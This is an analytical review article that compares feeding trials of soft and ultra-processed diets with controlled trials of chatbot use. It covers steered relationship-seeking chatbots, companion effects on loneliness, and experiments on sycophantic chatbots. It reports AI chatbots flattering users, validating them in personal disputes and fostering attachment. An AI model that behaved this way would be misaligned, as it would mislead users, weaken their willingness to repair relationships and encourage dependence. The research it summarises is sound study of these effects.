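Participants in the 2019 trial ate the ultra-processed meals faster and ate more of them, but the trial did not control eating speed, so it could not show whether eating faster made them eat more. Forde, Heuven and colleagues at Wageningen University in the Netherlands therefore compared two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed, in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025). They built both from ordinary Dutch products, choosing soft textures for one and textures that take more chewing for the other. Forty-one people ate both diets, each for 14 days, with a two-week break in between.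 The researchers matched the diets for energy density, portion size and how much people liked them, and told participants that the study was about types of protein. Only four guessed that it concerned texture or speed.

People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, or about 14% less. Of the 41 participants, 37 ate less on it, and the gap did not shrink over the two weeks. Participants rated both diets about 70 out of 100 for liking on average, and correcting for liking changed the gap by only 4 calories. Body weight did not differ between the diets, although participants lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow one.

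The diets were not perfectly matched, as fat supplied 33% of the calories served on the fast diet but only 22% on the slow one. Correcting for this reduces the gap to 310 calories. The effect was also smaller than earlier work would predict. As a rule of thumb from single meals, a 20% change in eating speed changes intake by about 10%. By that rule, the 43% difference in speed between the two diets should have changed intake by more than 20%.

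A smaller experiment separated the effects of texture and processing within single meals. O’Neill (2026), in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, describes a study in Singapore in which 50 adults ate four lunches: soft and hard ultra-processed meals, and soft and hard minimally processed ones. The soft ultra-processed lunch included instant mashed potato and a yoghurt drink, while the hard one had waffle fries and dried mango. People ate 21–26% less of the hard meals, and texture made more difference than processing.

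Intake varied by about 1,000 calories in Hall's four-diet trial, although eating rate was the same across the diets, and by 369 calories in the Wageningen trial, although energy density was the same. People can therefore overeat dense food without eating it faster, and can overeat soft food even when it is no denser. Neither trial varied both energy density and eating rate, so it is unknown how far the two effects add up over weeks.

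Some researchers have proposed that ultra-processed food weakens the hormonal signals that make people feel full. Van Bruinessen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods*, tested this in 32 of the Wageningen participants, who normally ate little ultra-processed food. The participants ate the same 552-calorie test meal before the trial and again near the end of each diet. Four appetite hormones responded the same way each time, though participants reported slightly more hunger after the ultra-processed diets. Two weeks may be too short for a hormonal change to appear.

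### Trials in everyday life

The UPDATE trial, led by researchers at University College London, ran for longer and let people eat at home. According to HealthDay (2025), 55 overweight or obese adults received two diets for eight weeks each, one ultra-processed and one minimally processed, and could eat as much as they wanted. Both diets followed the Eatwell Guide, the British government's advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

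So people can lose weight on a diet made almost entirely of ultra-processed food, at least if it follows official advice. They lost about twice as much on the minimally processed diet, but Rutigliani and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The difference appeared only in the first diet period. Ten participants dropped out during the minimally processed diet and two more in the break between diets, but none during the ultra-processed diet. Those who stayed reported sticking to the second diet less closely, which could explain why the difference disappeared. Participants also found the minimally processed meals less appealing, and Hall, a co-author of the trial, points out that these meals had a lower energy density. Either factor could have made people eat less.

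Two trials had stranger or less certain results. In Hamano's Japanese trial of 2024, nine overweight men ate each diet in hospital for a week. O'Neill reports that they ate 814 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, gained 1.1 kg more and chewed less per calorie, but Rutigliani and colleagues observe that the gap in intake was trivial by the end of the week. In Preston's trial of 2025, 43 young men ate each diet at home for three weeks. They lost weight on the minimally processed diet without eating measurably less, which suggests that their food records were incomplete or that something other than calories affected their weight.

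*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested whether a period on ultra-processed food changes how much 18- to 25-year-olds eat afterwards. The 27 participants spent two weeks on a diet with 81% of calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none, in either order. The diets were matched for energy density and provided just enough food to keep participants' weight steady. At a buffet after each diet, participants ate about the same amount. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this came from an exploratory subgroup comparison and needs another trial to confirm it. The overall result suggests that ultra-processed food does not generally increase appetite once the diet ends. Because portions were fixed, the trial does not show how much participants would have eaten during each diet if they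 could have had more.

### Does ultra-processed food cause weight gain?

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, of Purdue University, argue that the trials do not show that it does. They object that the trials had few participants, lasted only a few weeks and compared diets more extreme than any population eats. They also think the overeating in Hall's first trial was temporary. They conclude that if the daily decline of 25 calories had continued, the gap between the diets would have nearly vanished within another two weeks. They declare no conflicts of interest and report institutional funding.

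That forecast depends on how the trends are extrapolated. Intake on the unprocessed diet was also falling, by about 8 calories a day, although this decline was not statistically significant. If both trends continued, the gap would take about three weeks to close, but a trend measured over two weeks may not continue. In Wageningen, the gap between the soft and the chewy diet did not shrink. Still, nobody has shown that people keep eating 500 extra calories a day for months, and the 2019 trial cannot show whether they do.

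Rutigliani and colleagues also say that the 2019 excess occurred only at breakfast and lunch, which would suggest that particular meals were responsible. In their text, however, Hall and colleagues report a statistically significant excess of 108 calories at dinner, while in a caption in the same paper they say that dinner did not differ.

Small samples limit how far the results apply to other people, but 20 people are enough in a crossover trial to detect a difference as large and consistent as 508 calories a day. The extreme diets are a bigger problem for estimating what would happen if a typical American ate somewhat less ultra-processed food, which none of the trials tested directly.

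Trials that advised people to eat less ultra-processed food have not helped much either. In several, participants did not change their diets, or researchers did not record whether they had. In one year-long trial of adults with obesity, the group told to cut ultra-processed food to 5% of calories got down to about 14%, against 20% in the comparison group. They lost about 2% of their weight, while the comparison group lost 1%.

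Defining highly processed food is a further difficulty. Rutigliani and colleagues cite a study that used four classification systems to sort 7,447 people in Spain into fifths by how much of it they ate. NOVA and a system from the World Health Organization's cancer agency put only 28% of people in the same fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Higher intake was associated with higher body mass index under NOVA but not under the other three systems.

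They also point out that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% to almost 35% between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet barely changed. That is hard to reconcile with blaming the category as a whole, although foods within it could have become more calorie-dense, or portions larger.

O'Neill reads much the same trials and concludes that they consistently point to short-term overeating and weight gain, while acknowledging that they are small and brief. In UPDATE, people lost weight on the ultra-processed diet, but less than on the alternative. The two sides can disagree about this result because the diet did not make people heavier than they were at the start, but may have made them heavier than they would otherwise have been.

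A team of Danish, Dutch and British researchers reached a view between these two. After examining the existing trials, they found at best weak evidence that processing itself causes weight gain, according to *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?* (Ball, 2026). They attributed much of the effect to soft texture, high energy density and low fibre. They also suggested that people used to ultra-processed food ate less of the unprocessed meals because these were unfamiliar. However, participants in the 2019 trial rated the two diets as similarly familiar.

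Processing could still have effects of its own. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, describes a trial of two meals matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal caused a substantially larger rise in insulin and a slower shift towards burning carbohydrate. This difference in how the body handled a meal does not show that people ate more. *DGA-UP Study Protocol* (Hess, PromSchmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that will compare mostly ultra-processed and less-processed versions of guideline diets, but its focus is markers of heart and metabolic disease.

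The trials support the claim that energy-dense, soft food makes people eat more over days or weeks. This is narrower than the claim that ultra-processed food makes people fat, though many ultra-processed foods are energy-dense or soft. Hall's low-density diet suggests that any further effect of processing on intake is much smaller than the effect of energy density.

### Why liking is a poor guide

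Rutigliani and colleagues treat the similar pleasantness ratings as evidence against hyper-palatability. Their argument, like Ludwig's, is a stronger objection to the name than to the nutrient thresholds. Hall himself told IFT that the name may be a misnomer.

In Wageningen, people ate more of the meals they liked better, whichever diet they were on. But liking did not explain why they ate more on the soft diet than on the chewy one, and bliss-point tests would have missed this difference. None of these trials can show how much wanting contributed, because the main sign of it was the amount people ate. A later chatbot trial measured liking and wanting separately.

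Suppose a company had tested the two diets from the 2019 trial on its customers. They would have rated the meals about equally pleasant but eaten 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, whose ingredients also cost about 30% less. If the company had judged the diets by consumption, it would have picked the ultra-processed one without needing to know why people ate more or intending any harm. An A/B test that compares versions of a chatbot by session length also measures consumption.

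The label "ultra-processed" would not have helped a company much in predicting how much people would overeat. In Hall's four-diet trial, people ate about 170 to 1,000 extra calories a day on diets that were all at least 80% ultra-processed. "AI companion" may be an equally broad category, in which only some products hold people's attention far longer than they intended.

Food for the slow Wageningen diet cost €37 a day, and food for the fast one cost €36. Participants were equally satisfied with both diets but ate 15% less of the slow one by weight. A food company that switched to textures that people eat more slowly could therefore expect to sell less food to equally satisfied customers.

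## Controlled trials of repeated chatbot use

In the feeding trials, researchers changed the food and measured how much people ate. The closest counterpart for chatbots is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, changed how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people and followed the participants for a month. They also tracked liking and wanting separately, which the feeding trials could not do.

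### Setting the dose

The team used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta has released for anyone to modify. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies towards some trait. If *A* stands for the activations at that layer and *s* for the vector, the steered model carries on from:

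A + λs

The multiplier λ is the dose. To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

The trials used five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it. At 1 it was at its most sociable, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the relationship.

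An instruction such as "be friendly" would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to drop it. When simulated users asked prompted chatbots to be less friendly, their relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The scores of strongly steered versions changed by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model was as easy to persuade as the prompted ones, so the main comparison excludes it and compares the two positive doses (the "warm" versions below) with the two negative ones (the "cold" versions).

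In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. But the model's score on a standard sycophancy test also rose, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. The trials therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. 91% of those who started the conversations reached the end of the study, and dropout did not differ between the versions. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered follow-up questions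 about a month later.

### A month with a warm chatbot

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on 100-point scales. Over the month, warm versions scored 7.4 points higher than cold ones for likeability and 5.4 points higher for how engaging they were, but no higher for helpfulness. These ratings measure participants' opinions, not how much they used the chatbot.

Appeal peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, so relationship-seeking, like sugar, has a bliss point. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine's heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience make people sceptical. Attachment also peaked at the moderate dose, whereas larger doses of most addictive substances usually lead to more dependence.

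After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so each change accounted for about half of the narrowing. A company that judged the two by first impressions would overestimate the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. This matters because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, developers typically train chatbots on preferences that people express after a single interaction.

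Memory made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot or how engaging they found it. This is surprising because companion apps feature memory prominently, but a month of short conversations may give a chatbot little worth remembering.

Separation distress, the main measure of attachment, rose over the month even as the chatbots' appeal faded. At the end of each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher for warm versions than for cold ones. It rose at every dose, and faster at higher doses, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

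Kirk and colleagues treat separation distress as a sign of wanting. It is an imperfect one, since someone can be sad that a thing is over without doing anything to get it back. Two other measures come closer:

- At the end, participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% stayed. The rate was highest at the moderate dose, but warm versions as a group did not differ significantly from cold ones.
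- Participants who had used warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

So the evidence for increased wanting is mostly what people said about their feelings and plans. The one behavioural measure only partly supports it.

Warm versions also had no measurable effect on wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (chiefly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and another for social health (chiefly loneliness and social connection). After a month, the difference between warm and cold versions was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.05 for social health, neither distinguishable from zero. The trial was large enough that an average effect much above 0.1 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. People felt slightly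 better straight after talking to a warm version, by about 3 points out of 100, but that benefit also shrank over the month.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the political group ended up better off than people in the single-session trial while the emotional group did not. That comparison is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session.

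### One extra case in 20

Liking and wanting could have diverged in some participants without this showing in the averages. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted a trend to each participant's ratings, using likeability and engagingness to measure liking and separation distress to measure wanting. The table shows the share of participants with each combination of trends.

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
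|---|---|---|
| **Liking rises** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking falls** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The 23.4% whose wanting rose while their liking fell match the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, and Kirk and colleagues call it a signal of dependency forming. But the figure covers every version of the chatbot, including the cold ones. To estimate how much warmth adds, they used a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It gives the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be harmed:

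number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

If 6% of people on a drug get headaches, against 4% on a placebo, the difference is 0.02 and the number needed to harm is 50. A smaller number means a more harmful exposure.

One additional person showed the pattern for every 20 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of 5 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that about 26% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. Most of those who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The combination most like a real companion was a warm chatbot and emotional topics, which produced one additional case for every 12 people when compared with a cold chatbot and political topics.

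"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. People were sorted by the direction of each trend, so a slight rise in sadness counted the same as a steep one, and the jump in distress in the final week would have put many people in the "wanting rises" group. The analysis was also exploratory, and nobody diagnosed dependence. It is decent evidence that warmth makes the pattern somewhat more common, but it does not mean that one in 20 users of a warm chatbot becomes dependent on it.

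The trial also did not show that lonely people are especially susceptible to warmth. Participants with poorer social health at the start found the chatbots less engaging, yet expressed more interest in future AI companionship. Heavy AI users expressed much more interest than people who rarely used AI. But these differences appeared with all versions of the chatbot. In 104 tests of whether a personal characteristic changed the effect of combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics, no result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

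### The trend across 100 models

To test whether released models are getting warmer, Kirk and colleagues also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Another AI model scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the researchers' own chatbot at a dose of 0.27, roughly halfway between the unsteered version and the most appealing one.

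Competition for users' approval would produce this rise if relationship-seeking has a bliss point, in which case the rise should level off at around 0.5. But the trend alone doesn't show whether companies made models warmer on purpose or warmth was a by-product of training on people's ratings. The test also used a single reply to each prompt, so it provides little evidence of how a model behaves after weeks with the same user. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant increase in sycophancy after 2024, so flattery has not clearly increased with warmth across the industry.

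### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

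None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes, although the conversations differed. There was no measurable sign that an engaging voice made people more dependent or that personal conversations made them less lonely. People were somewhat less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot was the reason.

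The result that attracted more attention was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial did not randomise how long people used it, so this correlation is no better evidence of causation than a survey would be. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but someone who goes through a break-up in the second week may also be lonelier at the end of the month and use the chatbot more in the meantime. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not remove that effect. Use averaged only about five minutes a day, which makes it harder to believe that chatting caused much of the difference.

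### Relief from loneliness

The best-known evidence that companions help comes from a series of experiments with Americans recruited online. In one, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024) measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one activity.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
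| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, while YouTube produced no statistically significant change. The groups were small (32 to 58 people each), partly because about half of the original participants were excluded for failing a comprehension check. Including them did not change the results. The "person" was another paid participant typing to a stranger, which is a low standard for human contact, though it may be a fair one for people who would otherwise have no company.

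In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before sessions and 30.7 after. After sessions, they were less lonely overall than a control group who only filled in a daily questionnaire. But the control group's loneliness also fell during the week, averaging 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. People in the chatbot group therefore seem to have started their sessions about as lonely as people who had not been chatting. The experiment provides good evidence of relief after each session but no evidence that the relief builds up.

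De Freitas and colleagues also tested why companions reduce loneliness. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to a caring companion, an unemotional assistant or a chatbot that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the most limited chatbot. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the companion's advantage. Relationship-seeking can therefore benefit users in the short term. Asking people about loneliness immediately before and after a chat may hint at the expected answer, but a further experiment that asked only afterwards also found a benefit.

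Two trials that looked for lasting effects of chatbot use found none. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the university, and colleagues. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a fellow student they did not know, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of about nine percent. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the students and left people in a less negative mood.

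Li's explanation is that people also need to give support, which a chatbot cannot let them do. A simpler explanation may be that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out. It is also unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as elderly adults.

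Students who had texted another student were the most likely to keep going once the study ended, and those who had used Sam were less likely to. This suggests that after two weeks, students wanted to keep texting a stranger on the same course more than they wanted to keep using a supportive chatbot.

The other trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Contrary to what critics would predict, chatbot users reported a growing desire to connect with other people during the first two weeks.

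These results are more consistent than the headlines about them suggest. In the studies by Kirk, De Freitas and Li, warm chatbots improved people's mood or relieved their loneliness for a while after a conversation. Nobody has found that using them for two to four weeks makes people more or less lonely on average.

### Longer trials and lonelier people

Most of these participants were not especially lonely, so the trials may have missed the people who stand to gain most. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a five-month trial in which Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely Chinese students to use Replika or to receive their college's usual support, such as counselling services and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and less socially anxious.

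This is the strongest evidence so far of a lasting benefit, but it has clear weaknesses. The students reported their own loneliness and probably knew which group the researchers expected to improve. They also followed a detailed plan that included psychological assessments and regular conversations about their feelings, which is closer to a course of therapy than to ordinary use of a companion app. The plan may explain part of the benefit.

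Trials in clinical groups have the same problem, because they usually test chatbots built for treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth tested one, Therabot, for four weeks on people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. New Atlas reports that the trial had 106 participants and presents it as the first evidence beyond anecdote that such chatbots are valuable for mental health. The control group got access only after the four weeks, so the trial compares Therabot with waiting, not with other help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with students who did not get it. These results show that a chatbot designed to help can do so, but not that one designed to keep people talking will help as a side effect.

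Evidence on older adults is promising but thinner. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic pain and talked to a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly among those given an enhanced version of the routine. But everyone in the study used a voice assistant, and loneliness in De Freitas's control group fell over a week without any chatbot, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the assistant helped. The same review describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later. Like the finding about heavy use in Fang's trial, this is only a correlation.

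### Fixed sessions and free use

Hall's participants chose how much to eat, but Kirk's had one short conversation each weekday whichever version they were given. Kirk's trial therefore could not test whether people use tuned products more, which is the second of the five claims behind the food comparison. It measured how people felt about a warmer chatbot and what they expected to do later, but not how long they would have kept using it by choice, because they were paid to follow a schedule. Kirk and colleagues note that people grew to like the cold versions, but that it is unclear whether real customers would have used them long enough for that to happen.

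The fixed schedule also limits what the trial can show about harm. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes in a month. Kirk and colleagues think the most likely harm is displacement, in which heavy use takes time from sleep, exercise or friends, but so little use could hardly displace anything. Fang and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano, did ask participants about their social lives and found no effect of the assigned chatbot or version, but daily use was again modest. None of these trials tracked what people gave up to chat.

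Studies of people who use companions freely do point towards displacement. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness led people to chatbots and that using chatbots for companionship was followed by more loneliness. Following people over time helps establish which change came first, but it cannot rule out a third cause, such as bereavement or moving to a new city, that both isolates someone and leads them to a chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that researchers have documented displacement in some groups but have not yet measured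 it as a causal effect across the population.

A trial that settled the matter would randomly assign people who already use a companion to different versions of one, let them chat as much as they liked for several months, and record their sleep, time with friends, and use of the app. Companion makers are best placed to run it because they already compare versions in A/B tests and would mainly need to add questions about users' lives outside the app.

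## Experiments on whether users choose agreeable chatbots

A pudding maker adds sugar because buyers prefer the sweeter version. If chatbot users behave the same way, competition will push companies towards sycophancy whether or not anyone intends it. The month-long trials could not test this, because researchers assigned each person a chatbot. Other experiments have asked people to choose between more and less agreeable chatbots, or to say which they would use again.

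### A choice between three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 Americans. In the fifth, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it for three turns with each of three unlabelled chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking a side, and the third challenged the user's reasoning.

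When asked which of the three chatbots they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The topic and order of the conversations made no significant difference. Participants who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice.

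This is good evidence that many people like agreement when they first use a chatbot, although 45% preferred one that did not flatter them. It is weaker evidence about the market, because participants did not have to keep using the chatbot they chose. They also weren't offered the most obvious option, GPT-4o as OpenAI had released it. All three chatbots ran on that model, but because it already tends to flatter, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

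### How human company comes to feel

The other four experiments tested how agreeable chatbots affect people's views of their friends and families. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted. They wanted far more emotional support and validation from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical advice about equally from either. In the second, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one no better for practical advice, but higher for emotional support and validation, which people in the first experiment had mainly wanted from those close to them.

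In the third, 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations with one of the three chatbots. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic chatbot group than in the neutral group. Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the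 sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group.

They did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that human company seems less satisfying when a machine comes close to matching it. However, the fall in satisfaction was an exploratory result, and because it is relative to the neutral group, it could also mean that talking to the neutral chatbot made people a little happier with their friends.

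In this experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the weeks, especially by the sycophantic one. In Kirk's trial, that feeling declined. The two results may not conflict, because Kirk's team varied warmth rather than agreement, and half of their participants were discussing politics. But it is unsafe to assume that people tire of agreement as they tired of warmth.

### Being told you were right

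*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal disputes. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the narrator of a dispute in which users of a Reddit forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that sided with either the narrator or the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

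People whose chatbot took their side became surer that they had been right and were less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Their willingness was lower by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

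Participants also preferred the chatbot that took their side. They rated its replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted it 6–9% more. In both original experiments, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the harmful feature also drives engagement, so market forces alone are unlikely to remove it.

That conclusion depends heavily on what the agreeable chatbot was compared with. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. So the experiment shows that people would rather return to a chatbot that defends them than to one that condemns them. A 13% difference is modest given how harsh the other chatbot was. The researchers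 also did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot called it objective or fair about as often as those who talked to the critical one. They seem not to have noticed the sycophancy, whereas a buyer can taste extra sugar in food. People can recognise sycophancy when it is strong and they are asked about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than restrained ones.

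### Advice on 30 decisions

The main contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose survey of released models was part of a larger experiment. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or choosing investments. Most decisions had real money at stake. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided in one of three ways: without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or after a similar conversation with a chatbot told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

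The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument favoured the user's leaning. The obvious fear is that such a chatbot pushes people further the way they already lean, so that those who start on opposite sides end up further apart. The change in the distance between the two sides is:

change in gap = average shift of those leaning up − average shift of those leaning down

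With no chatbot, the final choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of those leaning up by 0.11 and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.10, so the gap shrank by 0.22, to 0.81. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

The likely reason is that even a flattering adviser mentions things people had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after the conversation, though flattery counteracted this improvement. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning. With that chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

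People did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task. The researchers honoured that choice for a small random share of participants. All three differences are tiny, and the last could easily be chance, but with about 10,000 conversations, the experiment would have detected any substantial demand for more sycophancy. The underlying model mattered about three times as much, and people preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o on all three measures. In this setting, a company would have gained more customers by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

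Based on these ratings, Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that chatbots are already near users' bliss point. They accept that people may respond differently when their identity or self-image is at stake.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement about demand disappears when the chatbots are compared on a single scale of agreeableness. The agreeable chatbot in Cheng's live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do, so that experiment compared roughly today's level with a much lower one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared today's level with a higher one. People could prefer today's level in both experiments.

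Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested versions of a model that were more and less agreeable than the default. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement but stay respectful. The table shows how much higher people rated each of the other versions than the objective one on a five-point scale, along with the model's accuracy in a separate test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

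| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

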